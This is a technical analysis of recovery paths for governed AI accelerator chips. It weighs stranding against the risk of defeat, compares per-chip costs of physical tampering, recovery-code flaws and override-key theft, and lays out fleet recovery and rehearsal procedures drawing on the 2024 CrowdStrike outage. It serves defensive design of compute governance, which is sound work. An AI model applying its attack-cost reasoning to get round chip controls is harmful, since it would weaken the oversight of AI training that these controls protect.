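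*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) uses the 13 root servers of the internet's domain name system to show why spare copies help against some threats and not others. Fires and hardware faults at separate sites will almost never disable all 13 together. An attacker who must guess a different password for each server faces about 13 times the work. But if all the servers share a software defect, an attacker can break into all of them with little more effort than breaking into one. And if corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole system, each extra server gives an attacker another way in. Each extra recovery path does the same for a chip.

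### A worked example

Suppose a designer is considering three paths:

| Path | Chance that it fails (f) | Chance of a usable weakness (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware fallback | 10% | 0.5% |
| Recovery mode | 5% | 2% |
| Override key | 2% | 1% |

Suppose c is 0.5% and each chip has a 10% chance of one wrongful lockdown during its life. In a fleet of 9,000 chips, about 900 will then need to be recovered.

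| Paths on the chip | Stranding after a lockdown | Expected stranded chips | Defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 10.5% | 94 | 0.5% |
| Fallback and recovery mode | 1.0% | 9 | 2.5% |
| All three | 0.51% | 5 | 3.5% |

With fallback alone, the fleet loses just over 1% of its chips, likely more than operators would tolerate given the rough cost figures at the start. Adding recovery mode cuts the loss to 0.1%. The override key then saves only about four more chips, because common-cause failures cause nearly all the remaining losses.

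The risk of defeat is different because a flaw in recovery code usually affects every chip of the same model. A 2.5% chance of defeat is therefore roughly a 2.5% chance of losing control of the whole fleet. An authority could reasonably fear that more than the steady loss of nine chips, even if the average loss were the same.

### When another path is worth adding

Let S be the cost of stranding one chip, D the harm from one defeated chip, and p the chance of a lockdown. An extra path is worth adding if

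S × p × (fall in stranding) > D × (rise in defeat).

Adding recovery mode to fallback lowers stranding by 9.45 percentage points and raises defeat by 1.99. With p at 10%, adding it is worthwhile only if stranding a chip is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a defeat. The override key lowers stranding by a further 0.49 points and raises defeat by 0.98, so it is worthwhile only if stranding is more than about 20 times as bad.

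Most authorities would probably consider a defeat worse than a stranding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses a price of $30,000 for an Nvidia H100. If replacing the chip were the only cost of stranding, recovery mode would be worthwhile only if the harm from each defeated chip were below about $14,000, or $128 million for all 9,000. The limit for the override key would be about $1,500 per chip, or $13.5 million for the fleet. Lost work raises the cost of stranding, but the harm from a forbidden training run could easily exceed either limit.

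The result depends heavily on how many chips lock down. If only 1% ever do, the two thresholds rise to about 21 and 200. If one bad update locks every chip, the thresholds fall to about 0.2 and 2. The best reason to add a second or third path is therefore to recover from a mistake that affects the whole fleet, such as the faulty version 8 or the mistyped approver keys, rather than from the occasional broken chip.

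Operators bear most of the loss when a chip is stranded, but the harm falls largely on other people when someone defeats the lock. An operator should therefore be free to give up a recovery path, for example by turning off a manufacturer's override, an option Hillier and Zhang describe. Only the authority should be able to add a path.

### Choosing paths that repair different faults

The order in the worked example makes a better two-path design easy to miss. Pairing fallback with an override key instead of recovery mode lowers stranding to 0.70% and defeat to 1.5%.

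Average failure rates are a poor basis for choosing recovery paths, because different paths repair different faults. Littlewood and Strigini warn that claims of independent failure are "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, separately written versions of the same program tended to fail on the same inputs, although using several versions was still much more reliable on average than using one.

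Their formula, which they apply to pairs of intrusion detectors, also works for recovery paths:

P(A and B both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Q_A and Q_B are the average failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the failure rates for each kind of fault. The covariance, cov, is positive if both paths tend to fail on the same faults and negative if each tends to work on the faults where the other fails.

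Suppose 90% of lockdowns come from firmware faults and 10% from wrong rules or licence problems. Fallback and recovery mode are good at replacing firmware but poor at correcting rules. Add a narrow override that can correct rules but can't repair firmware at all:

| Chance of failure | Firmware faults | Rule and licence faults | All lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 1% | 91% | 10% |
| Recovery mode | 0.5% | 45.5% | 5% |
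| Both of these | 0.005% | 41% | 4.1% |
| Narrow override | 100% | 2% | 90% |
| All three | 0.005% | 0.8% | 0.09% |

Fallback and recovery mode have the same average failure rates as before, but both now fail in 4.1% of lockdowns instead of 0.5%. Adding the narrow override cuts the joint failure rate from 4.1% to 0.09%, even though the override fails nine times in ten on its own, because it repairs the faults that the other two leave behind. It is worth adding if stranding is about 2.4 times as bad as defeat, compared with 20 times in the first example.

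The value of recovery mode also depends on how many firmware faults fallback already fixes. If the chip already has fallback and the narrow override, and fallback fixes 99% of firmware faults, recovery mode is worth adding only above a ratio of about 20. If fallback fixes only 90%, because bugs often reach both firmware banks before anyone notices, that threshold falls to about 2.2.

A designer should therefore estimate each path's failure rate separately for each cause of lockdown and look for causes that no path covers. The designer can then choose paths that are each strong where the others are weak, an approach Littlewood and Strigini call *tailored diversity*. On these figures, three narrow paths that cover different causes can be easier to justify than two general ones that overlap.

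### What the paths should share

The independence assumption matters far more for stranding than for defeat. However the weaknesses are correlated, the chance of defeat with all three paths is between 2%, the largest single value of a, and 3.5%, the sum of all three values. Leaving aside common causes, the chance that all three paths fail is 0.01% if they fail independently, but it could be as high as 2% if they don't. A designer who wrongly assumes independence could underestimate this part of the risk by a factor of 200.

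Adding more recovery paths cannot bring stranding below c. With fallback and recovery mode, lowering c from 0.5% to 0.1% cuts stranding from 1.0% to 0.6%. This gives most of the reduction that the override key gave in the first example, without giving attackers another target. Common causes worth removing include a single store for all the recovery images and a single login server that every technician needs.

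A second delivery route can also help. Suppose recovery mode's 5% failure rate consists of 4% from the BMC failing to deliver the image and 1% from everything else. A service port that works nine times in ten when the BMC fails would reduce the total to about 1.4%. The stranding rate with two paths would then fall from 1.0% to 0.64%, a reduction nearly three quarters as large as the one from adding the override key. The port gives an attacker another place to probe, but the chip still makes the same signature check.

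It is harder to decide whether the paths should share a signature verifier. If they do, a bug that rejects valid signatures blocks every path, which is a reason to build separate verifiers. But a bug in any one of those verifiers could let an operator in without a valid signature.

Suppose a flaw in a shared verifier accounts for 0.4 percentage points of each path's weakness. Counting that flaw once instead of three times lowers the chance of defeat from 3.5% to 2.7%. Using separate verifiers to lower c from 0.5% to 0.3% would be worthwhile only if stranding were about 39 times as bad as defeat. One small, heavily tested verifier looks like the better choice, especially if the chip also uses it at every normal start.

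If all of a chip's recovery paths depend on one key, losing that key blocks every path. Giving each path its own key with narrow powers avoids this and limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. But if each key can release the chip completely, separate keys give a thief more targets.

Improving one recovery path can lower the chance of defeat as much as removing another. *Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (2018), which models how to divide a security budget, treats redundancy, diversity and *hardening* (making it less likely that an attacker finds a flaw) as separate costs. In the worked example, reducing recovery mode's weakness from 2% to 1% lowers the chance of defeat with three paths from 3.5% to 2.5%. Leaving out the override key would have the same effect.

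### Requiring two checks in one path

To use a chip with Petrie's embedded off-switches without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of its thousands of small circuits without damaging the logic around them, whereas attackers normally have to succeed only once. Petrie also proposes putting several different circuit designs on each chip, including some without any cryptography, so that one flaw does not disable them all. But an override that could license every circuit would let its holder bypass all of them.

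A designer can apply the same principle within a recovery path by requiring two independent checks. Suppose the chip accepts a recovery image only if it has a valid firmware signature and a separate approval from the override holders, verified by a different circuit. Using the earlier figures for recovery mode and the override key, the chance that an operator can bypass both checks is 2% × 1% = 0.02%. But the combined path fails if either part fails, which happens 6.9% of the time.

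| Design | Stranding after a lockdown | Defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback, with recovery mode as a separate path | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Fallback, with a recovery path that needs both checks | 1.2% | 0.52% |

Stranding becomes slightly more likely, and defeat becomes nearly five times less likely. This is a very good tradeoff if the two checks are independent. If every weakness that defeats the override check also defeats the firmware check, the chance of defeat is 1.5%, which is still better than with a separate recovery mode. But even a routine firmware repair has to wait for the override holders.

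Voting is a compromise between the two arrangements. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following any two that agree, so that one faulty or compromised processor can't determine the result alone. They add that extra manufacturers may increase the risk that somebody uses a compromised processor to sabotage the chip.

### The cost of an attack per chip

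The first model treats a weakness as either usable or not, but an attacker also has to consider cost. If an attack costs F to develop and a further m for each chip, the cost per chip for N chips is

F / N + m.

*Strategic Remote Attestation* (2021), a game-theoretic study of attacks on connected devices, makes the same distinction. The attacker pays the cost of developing an exploit once for each class of device, no matter how many devices of that class it attacks.

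As an illustration, a physical attack on the enclosure might cost $1 million to develop, plus $5,000 per chip. Finding and using a flaw in the recovery code might cost $2 million up front, plus $50 per chip. Stealing an override key that can release chips completely might cost $20 million up front, plus $10 per chip.

| Chips attacked | Physical attack | Flaw in recovery code | Key theft |
|---|---|---|---|
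| 100 | $15,000 | $20,050 | $200,010 |
| 9,000 | $5,111 | $272 | $2,232 |
| 100,000 | $5,010 | $70 | $210 |
| 1,000,000 | $5,001 | $52 | $30 |

The physical attack is cheapest for up to about 200 chips, the code flaw for about 200 to 450,000, and key theft for anything larger. An operator who wants a few unrestricted chips may therefore ignore the recovery paths, while one who wants a data centre full of them will probably examine those paths first. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, also prioritises stopping cheap attacks that scale to thousands of chips.

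The table can be used to test any proposed recovery path. The path becomes the cheapest way to defeat governance if exploiting it costs less per chip, at the relevant number of chips, than every existing attack. For 9,000 chips, finding a flaw in the recovery code would have to cost about $46 million before the physical attack became cheaper. For 100 chips, the threshold is $1.5 million. If finding the flaw costs only $2 million, spending more on the enclosure does almost nothing to stop a large operator.

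The size of the enclosure can change this result. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who opens one enclosure around many accelerators gets access to all of them at once. If $5,000 of work opened a rack of 72 chips and no further work were needed, the physical cost would fall to about $69 per chip, and the physical attack would be the cheapest for up to about 51,000 chips. Opening a rack may well cost more than opening a single-chip enclosure, but a designer who chooses rack-sized enclosures can't assume that physical attacks are too laborious to scale.

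Total cost matters as well, because some attackers cannot afford the initial investment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls hardware tamper-resistant if tampering costs more than some relevant attackers can spend, and tamper-proof only if it costs more than any of them can spend. An operator with $10 million could pay for the code flaw but not the key theft, however many chips it owned. The main adversary Petrie considers for the off-switches is a secret $1 billion project that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could afford all three attacks, so their cost alone would not stop it.

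A state may also be able to insert a backdoor during design or manufacturing, which would reach an entire production run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that this is a more serious danger than altering chips one by one, which even states could not do economically for thousands of chips. A backdoor has a high fixed cost but costs almost nothing per chip. Removing recovery paths would do little to prevent this attack, although it would leave less code in which to hide a backdoor.

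Designers can make large attacks more expensive by limiting how many chips each successful attack unlocks. Petrie proposes different authorisation keys for different batches. If the 100,000 chips in the example use ten override keys and each key costs $20 million to steal, the attacker's cost per chip rises from $210 to $2,010. Keeping all ten keys in the same building would lose most of that benefit. Separate keys also don't protect against a code flaw, because every batch runs the same code.

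### Limiting the damage from a defeat

A path that can restore only a limited state is less dangerous than one that restores full use. Suppose the override key is meant to open only diagnostic mode, and only one weakness in ten would let an operator get past that mode. The expected harm falls by about 90%, so the threshold for adding the key in the first example drops from 20 to 2. The designer has to judge the harm by what an attacker could do through a flaw, which may be more than the command is supposed to allow.

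Detection can deter an operator who has something to lose. Let G be the value of forbidden use per chip, L the penalty per chip if the authority catches the operator, and d the chance of being caught. If an operator who is caught gains nothing, an attack is worthwhile when

(1 − d) × G − d × L > F / N + m.

If the forbidden use is worth $20,000 per chip and the penalty is $30,000, using the code flaw on 9,000 chips is profitable as long as the chance of being caught is below about 39%. Without a penalty, it is profitable up to about 99%. The case without a penalty resembles the situation of a state that has openly abandoned a treaty.

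Some attacks are much easier to detect than others. If an operator has physically altered 900 of 9,000 chips and the damage is visible, an inspector who examines 30 chips at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered chip. An attack that exploits a code flaw may leave no visible trace.

Once the authority discovers a weakness, it can try to close the path. If it does so 90 days after the first misuse, on chips with a four-year working life, the operator gets about 6% of the forbidden computing time it could otherwise have had. That may still be enough for a training run like the one Petrie and Aarne cite, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 chips. An operator with 9,000 chips could finish a comparable run well before the authority acted.

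Some paths are also harder to close than others. The authority can revoke a stolen key if the chip has a spare, but a flaw in the boot ROM, like the one in NVIDIA's Tegra processors, may last as long as the chip.

Old firmware releases can multiply the risk even though lists of recovery paths don't include them. As Petrie notes in the firmware proposal, attackers can exploit a flaw in any signed release until the chip's minimum version rises above it. If each release has an independent 0.5% chance of a serious flaw and the chip still accepts 12 of them, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 5.8%. Accepting only the latest two reduces it to 1.0%. Releases usually share most of their code, so the real difference would be smaller, but retiring old recovery images may improve security more than removing a whole path.

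### Inputs that nobody has measured

Published estimates for AI chips are too scarce to replace the invented figures. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best current enclosures, but say the extra cost per device is hard to estimate. In an informal forum comment, jonathan h estimated that one physical modification would probably cost less than $1,000. The commenter has also advertised jobs at TamperSec, which makes secure enclosures for AI hardware, so there may be a commercial interest in making such attacks look cheap. Petrie gives reasons to expect more difficulty, including the tiny features on advanced chips and the number of precise changes that distributed off-switches would require.

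The main conclusion still holds if the physical attack costs $1,000 per chip instead of $5,000. Exploiting the code flaw then becomes cheaper at about 1,050 chips instead of 200, and for 9,000 chips it costs about a quarter as much as the physical attack.

The chances of a usable weakness are even less certain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. The count doesn't show how many would have let an owner escape rules like those on a governed accelerator, but it makes a lifetime risk of 0.5% to 2% per path look optimistic for complex code. If all three values of a were ten times higher, the chance of defeat would be 5% with fallback alone, 24% with recovery mode added and 32% with all three. Recovery mode would then be worth adding only if stranding were at least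 about 20 times as bad as defeat, and the override key only if it were more than about 156 times as bad.

Better data would help with ordinary operators, but not much with states. Littlewood and Strigini consider statistical prediction nearly impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. They still recommend probability models, because some comparisons between designs hold over a wide range of inputs. For example, a third path that shares the failures of the first two adds risk for little benefit, whatever the value of a. The model can't determine how bad a defeat would be, which is a political judgement that the authority should make openly before engineers choose the paths.

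Operators can measure the failure rates, f, before an emergency by locking some of their own chips and trying to recover them. They should record the cause they simulated in each test, because a path that restores every chip locked by corrupted firmware may fail on every chip locked by a wrong rule.

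## Carrying out and rehearsing a fleet recovery

A recovery path that restores one test chip may be too slow for a fleet of 100,000, because somebody has to find the cause, obtain the signatures and reach every server. No governed fleet has carried out such a recovery, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary computers.

### The CrowdStrike recovery of July 2024

CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon software runs inside the core of Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out an update that made Windows crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

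The update contained new detection rules and no program code. One rule used a 21st input, but the Falcon program supplied only 20. The tool that checked new rules also assumed 21 inputs, so it approved the update. The program had never had to read the 21st input in earlier tests or in four earlier releases.

CrowdStrike already released new program versions in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent out these rule updates without such precautions. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), new rules now go to a test group and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each and a rollback if problems appear. The authority governing a fleet should release rules as carefully as firmware, because a bad rule can lock just as many chips.

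Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. Somebody had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the file. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* told US public bodies to expect manual repair of every affected device, and Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers.

Disk encryption made the work harder. Many companies use BitLocker, which requires a recovery key before anyone can repair a disk from outside Windows. Without that key, Microsoft's recovery tool could not reach the faulty file, according to heise online's *CrowdStrike outages*. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that some organisations could not get their keys because of the outage itself. *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage* (Miller, 2024) reports that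 those without a plan for BitLocker faced expensive hands-on repairs. A governed fleet could have the same problem if its operator keeps the BMC passwords, the list of chips or the signed recovery images on servers that the lockdown has stopped.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July, three days into the outage. By 24 July, the number of Windows machines running its software was more than 97% of what it had been a week earlier, and by 29 July it was about 99%, which is within normal weekly variation. These figures include machines that never crashed, so they do not show what share of the crashed machines had recovered.

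### Microsoft's remote repair feature

Microsoft has since built a way to repair such machines over the internet. Its *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* describes how a computer that repeatedly fails to start enters a small recovery system, connects to Microsoft and looks for a fix. If Microsoft has published one, the computer installs it and restarts. Otherwise the owner has to use the older repair tools. The computer needs a wired connection or a supported Wi-Fi network, and administrators can store the Wi-Fi password in advance.

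The feature was in use by December 2026. Microsoft turned it on automatically for Professional-edition computers that no organisation manages (*Releasing Windows 11 Builds 26100.7918 and 26200.7918 to the Release Preview Channel*, 2026), but it stays off on managed computers unless the organisation enables it.

Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, prepares its computers to look for fixes by default and reports which computers have recovered (Cable, *Windows Autopatch*, 2025). An administrator has to approve each fix unless the organisation has chosen automatic approval (Microsoft, *Granular controls for multiple updates in Windows Autopatch*, 2026). Administrators can also pause a fix that causes trouble. Microsoft's monthly summary of 1 December, *Windows news you can use* (2026), lists these controls as new features.

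The recovery mode in a governed accelerator's boot ROM could support a similar service, in which the authority signs the fix and the operator approves its delivery. Since June 2026, companies have been able to use a second Windows feature to return a whole PC to an earlier state (Vargas, 2026, *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available*). That feature would be a poor model for a governed chip because it would also restore old rules and licence time that had already been used.

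### Eight steps, in order

The order of a fleet recovery matters because a hasty repair can destroy evidence or spread a second fault.

| Step | Who decides | What shows that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the faulty update | The authority's duty officer, alone | The number of chips with the update keeps rising |
| 2. Preserve evidence | The authority chooses the chips, and the operator copies their data | Somebody has restarted or repaired a chip before copying its logs |
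| 3. Identify the cause | Engineers from the authority and the manufacturer | A test chip with the same firmware and rules does not lock |
| 4. Choose the least powerful path that can work | The authority, with the override holders if the path needs them | The request asks for more permission than the repair needs |
| 5. Repair a small group | The operator schedules it, and the authority sets the tests | A chip fails in a new way or locks again |
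| 6. Attest the group's state | The authority | A chip's signed report differs from the expected one |
| 7. Widen the repair | The authority and the operator together, though either can stop it | Failures in one group exceed a limit set beforehand |
| 8. Close the emergency authorisation | The authority, with confirmation from the override holders | A chip still accepts an emergency message |

One person should be able to stop the update without asking anybody, because a needless pause does little harm. If operators install an update on 500 servers every 20 minutes, a delay of 78 minutes lets it reach 2,000 servers. Operators also need to halt the background copy that would overwrite the old firmware in the second bank. The authority may need to issue licences that still accept the old version.

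The operator should copy the logs, attestation reports and override counts before cutting the power, since a restart erases some of this data. The authority should pick some locked chips at random and leave them untouched until it knows the cause. If a second cause affects 2% of the fleet, a sample of 150 chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one chip affected by it.

Monitoring software may stop recording during a recovery, when records are most needed. NVIDIA's Mission Control, which tests and repairs the company's large AI systems, automatically turns off periodic health alarms during firmware upgrades and repairs. This prevents many false alarms, but the operator of a governed fleet should keep a separate record running throughout.

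**Identifying the cause.** The engineers should reproduce the lockdown on a test chip and fix it there. They also need to sort the locked chips by cause, because some may have locked in the same week for a rule violation. An operator could use the mass outage to get those chips released with the rest.

**Choosing the path.** Operators try recovery paths in order of how much harm their misuse could do, starting with the least. A corrected rule or firmware file comes first, because the chip still runs its normal checks on it. Recovery mode comes next, then an override that opens only diagnostic mode. An override that names new approvers comes last, even if it would be quicker.

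The operator should repair a single server first, in case the repair does permanent damage. NVIDIA's update procedure for GB200 racks offers an initial dry run that lists the components that will change. The next group must be large enough to reveal uncommon failures. If the repair fails on 1% of chips, a group of ten eight-chip servers has only a 55% chance of including at least one failure, while a group of 38 has a 95% chance. The group should include every hardware revision in the fleet.

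The authority can shorten the waiting period by giving this group licences that last one hour. Each chip then has to read a renewal within the hour, a test that the faulty version 8 in the earlier example would have failed.

**Attesting the group.** Mission Control compares each server's firmware with a file of expected versions. This helps the operator find incomplete repairs, but the authority needs each chip's own signed report. Hillier and Zhang recommend that these reports cover the owner's keys, the chip's ownership state, the keys used to approve the running firmware and measurements of the firmware. A governed chip's report should also include its rule set, minimum version, licence and override count. In Hillier and Zhang's design, the operator must also reinstall the owner's keys after a vendor override.

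As the repair is extended to more servers, a sensible rule might stop the work if more than ten in a group of 500 fail. The software can also limit mistakes, as NVIDIA's does by capping how many machines one action may affect. But new users of Mission Control get administrator rights by default. An operator should change that setting well before an emergency, when many extra people may need accounts.

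The emergency authorisation should end once most of the fleet has recovered, although staff will want to keep it open for the few chips still locked. If 99% of 100,000 chips have recovered, 1,000 remain. These should need a new request with its own list, because someone could easily use an open authorisation for "the rest" to unlock a chip that should stay locked. The override holders should then replace any key used in an irregular ceremony.

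### How long the repair takes

Suppose one bad update locks all 100,000 accelerators in a fleet of 12,500 servers. If the operator can repair 500 servers at a time remotely and each group takes 20 minutes, the work takes

(12,500 / 500) × 20 minutes = 500 minutes,

or about 8.3 hours. If technicians have to visit every server and spend 15 minutes at each, the fleet needs 3,125 hours of labour. Forty technicians would need about 78 hours of continuous work, which is nearly ten days of eight-hour shifts, before counting travel.

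The 20 minutes may be optimistic. In NVIDIA's sample output for a GB200 compute tray, updating the BMC alone takes 13 minutes. The tray then needs a power cycle, during which the BMC is unavailable for several minutes. The GPU firmware comes in a second package that requires another power cycle. Repairing both could easily take 40 minutes, which would double the total to 16.7 hours. A governed chip that needs only a small corrected file could be much faster.

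The management network also limits how fast a fleet can recover. NVIDIA's example package for the GPUs and related parts is 114 mebibytes, so 500 copies come to about 60 gigabytes. Sending them over a shared link of one gigabit per second takes eight minutes. An operator can avoid this delay by storing a copy in each rack beforehand.

Some remote repairs also need a working host. NVIDIA's instructions for its standalone update tool require the server's operating system to be running for part of the GPU update. If the lockdown stops the host from starting, operators have to find another way to do that step or wait for a technician.

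A mixed repair is more likely than a purely remote or purely manual one. If 5% of the servers do not respond to the remote repair, 625 need a visit, and 40 technicians can repair them in about four hours if the technicians are where the failures are. If all 625 servers are at one site with five technicians, the work takes 31 hours.

When repair is fast, slow diagnosis also accounts for a larger share of the downtime. In the 8.3-hour case, the average chip waits about four hours for repair, and the fleet loses about 17,000 chip-days. Each day spent finding the cause before repair begins adds another 100,000 chip-days. An operator with good remote access may therefore gain more from a test bench that can reproduce a fault quickly than from repairing chips in larger groups.

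### Signing 100,000 overrides

The number of signatures needed depends on the recovery path. Fixing the faulty version 8 takes only one corrected file, version 9, which every chip accepts. Fixing the mistyped approver keys described earlier takes far more signatures, because every chip needs an override signed over its own fresh challenge. Under a three-of-five rule, the total is 300,000.

Approving each chip by hand would not work. At 30 seconds per chip, each of the three holders would need 833 hours, or 35 days of nonstop work. If challenges expire after 72 hours, as suggested earlier, each holder could approve at most 8,640 chips before the remaining challenges expired. Holders working at that pace for three days would also check little of what they approved.

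The holders can instead approve a fixed list once. The list names every chip, the one command each may receive, and when the approval expires. Two designs can turn that approval into messages the chips accept.

In the first, each holder loads the approved list into a signing device, which then signs challenges automatically, but only for that command and chips on the list. At ten signatures per second, a device needs 2.8 hours for the whole fleet. Remote repair uses about 3.3 signatures per second, so signing would stay ahead of it. The signing device must enforce the list itself, because an attacker may control the computer that sends it requests. The drawback is that the override keys stay connected and active for hours.

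The second design collects the challenges first. The operator gathers one from every chip, and the authority combines them into a *hash tree*, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value is left. Each holder signs that one value. A tree of 17 levels has room for

2¹⁷ = 131,072

entries, so each chip needs just the signatures and 17 hashes to confirm that its own challenge was in the approved list. The keys can go back in their safes after one ceremony. However, any chip that loses power before the repair also loses its challenge and has to wait for another list, and the designer must build the tree check into the chip from the start.

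The second design suits override keys better, since holders should rarely take them out of storage. The extra code is small, but it goes in the part of the chip that most needs to be free of bugs.

Because a single approval covers the whole list, the list's contents are very important. If the operator slips in 200 chips that locked for breaking a rule, a holder who checks 300 random entries has only a 45% chance of finding any of them. Each holder should therefore use its own software to compare every entry with the chip's signed report and with the authority's record of rule violations. Nobody should be able to add a chip after the approval.

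Licences can cause a second delay. A fleet of 100,000 chips on ninety-day licences normally needs about 46 renewals an hour. If every repaired chip also needs a new licence, an 8.3-hour recovery requires 12,000 licences an hour, about 260 times the usual load. A service that could issue only 1,000 an hour would take 100 hours, longer than repairing the servers by hand.

| Task | Assumption | Time for the fleet |
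|---|---|---|
| Remote repair | 500 servers at a time, 20 minutes each | 8.3 hours |
| Remote repair with two packages | 500 servers at a time, 40 minutes each | 16.7 hours |
| Repair by hand | 40 technicians, 15 minutes per server | 78 hours |
| Approval of each chip by hand | 30 seconds per chip | 833 hours for each holder |
| Automatic signing from an approved list | 10 signatures per second on each device | 2.8 hours |
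| New licences | 1,000 an hour | 100 hours |

### Rehearsing the recovery

Many of these times are guesses until someone tries the procedure. Microsoft's recovery feature has a test mode that simulates a repair before any real failure, and a governed fleet needs a similar mode for routine checks. The authority also needs full drills, because a simulation cannot show whether a chip burns its fuses correctly or whether three people will answer the phone at night.

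Every override permanently uses up a fuse, so operators should practise on test chips with real fuses, not on production chips. The test chips should have the same silicon and public keys as the production chips, because a drill with special test keys would miss a factory mistake like the one in the PKfail case. Key holders can safely sign with their real keys if each message works only on one named test chip.

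The test chips for these drills would cost little. If each chip allows 16 overrides, as suggested earlier, and is used in four drills a year with two overrides per drill, a set of five lasts two years. Over four years the authority would need ten chips, which would cost $300,000 at $30,000 each, or 0.01% of the price of the fleet.

To rehearse for absent key holders, the person running the drill should choose two of the five holders by lot and forbid them to answer. The other three must then produce a valid override within the time limit, using only the contact details on file. Another drill should remove a third holder. The override should then fail, and the staff should have to call on the agreed substitutes. If somebody finds a quicker way to get the third signature, the drill has uncovered a serious weakness.

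To rehearse for a dead management network, staff at one site should disconnect that network, the password store and the server that holds the recovery images. Technicians then have to repair perhaps 20 servers through their service ports, which tests whether 15 minutes per server is realistic. Small changes can break an old procedure. On GB200 systems, for example, NVIDIA is replacing the BMC's "root" account with "admin", so a recovery script that still logs in as "root" would fail.

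**Spare hardware.** A large recovery will permanently disable a few chips, because a tamper response fires by mistake or an update to the root of trust goes wrong. If one chip in a thousand fails this way, the fleet loses 100 chips, probably in almost 100 different servers. A site that replaces whole eight-chip boards would need nearly 100 spare boards to restore every server. The drill should include replacing a board and enrolling the new chips under the rules. Spares should stay locked and unlicensed until they are enrolled, and somebody should count them, since an ungoverned spare would be worth stealing.

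Drills should also test whether staff stop the repair when they should. The person running the drill could make a few repaired test chips report the wrong rule set and see whether anyone halts the work. Staff who have spent ten hours bringing servers back may be tempted to dismiss a strange report as a monitoring fault.

### What a reviewer should accept

The reviewer should see the whole procedure work on a group of real servers with test chips, within time limits that the authority and operator agreed on beforehand. A recovery that meets those limits still fails if it leaves chips out of compliance with the rules.

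Every recovered chip must provide attestation, but the reviewer should also test whether the chips enforce their rules. The reviewer can choose a random sample of chips after the repair, submit a harmless job that the rules forbid and check that each chip rejects it. The reviewer should also let a short licence expire on these chips and confirm that they stop. If 300 chips all pass, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet would fail. In a fleet of 100,000, there could still be almost 1,000 ungoverned chips, so the sample cannot replace attestation of the rest.

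The minimum firmware version and the list of revoked keys must be at least as strict as before the lockdown. Any licence time the chip had used must still count as used. No debugging permission should remain active.

To test expiry, the drill should produce more emergency messages than it needs. The reviewer keeps perhaps 20 unused ones and submits them after the deadline to the chips they were made for, all of which must reject them. The reviewer should repeat the test with messages that have already worked once, and again after restarting the chips, in case a restart resets the timer. If a signing device used an approved list, it should also refuse a new challenge from a chip on that list after the deadline.

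The public log should then match the chips' override counters, and one final list should record each of the 100,000 chips as recovered, still locked, destroyed or replaced. A missing chip is more worrying than a locked one, because hardware is easier to remove from a data centre unnoticed during the confusion of a recovery. If 12 chips are missing, the reviewer should withhold approval until somebody finds them or an inspector confirms what happened to them.
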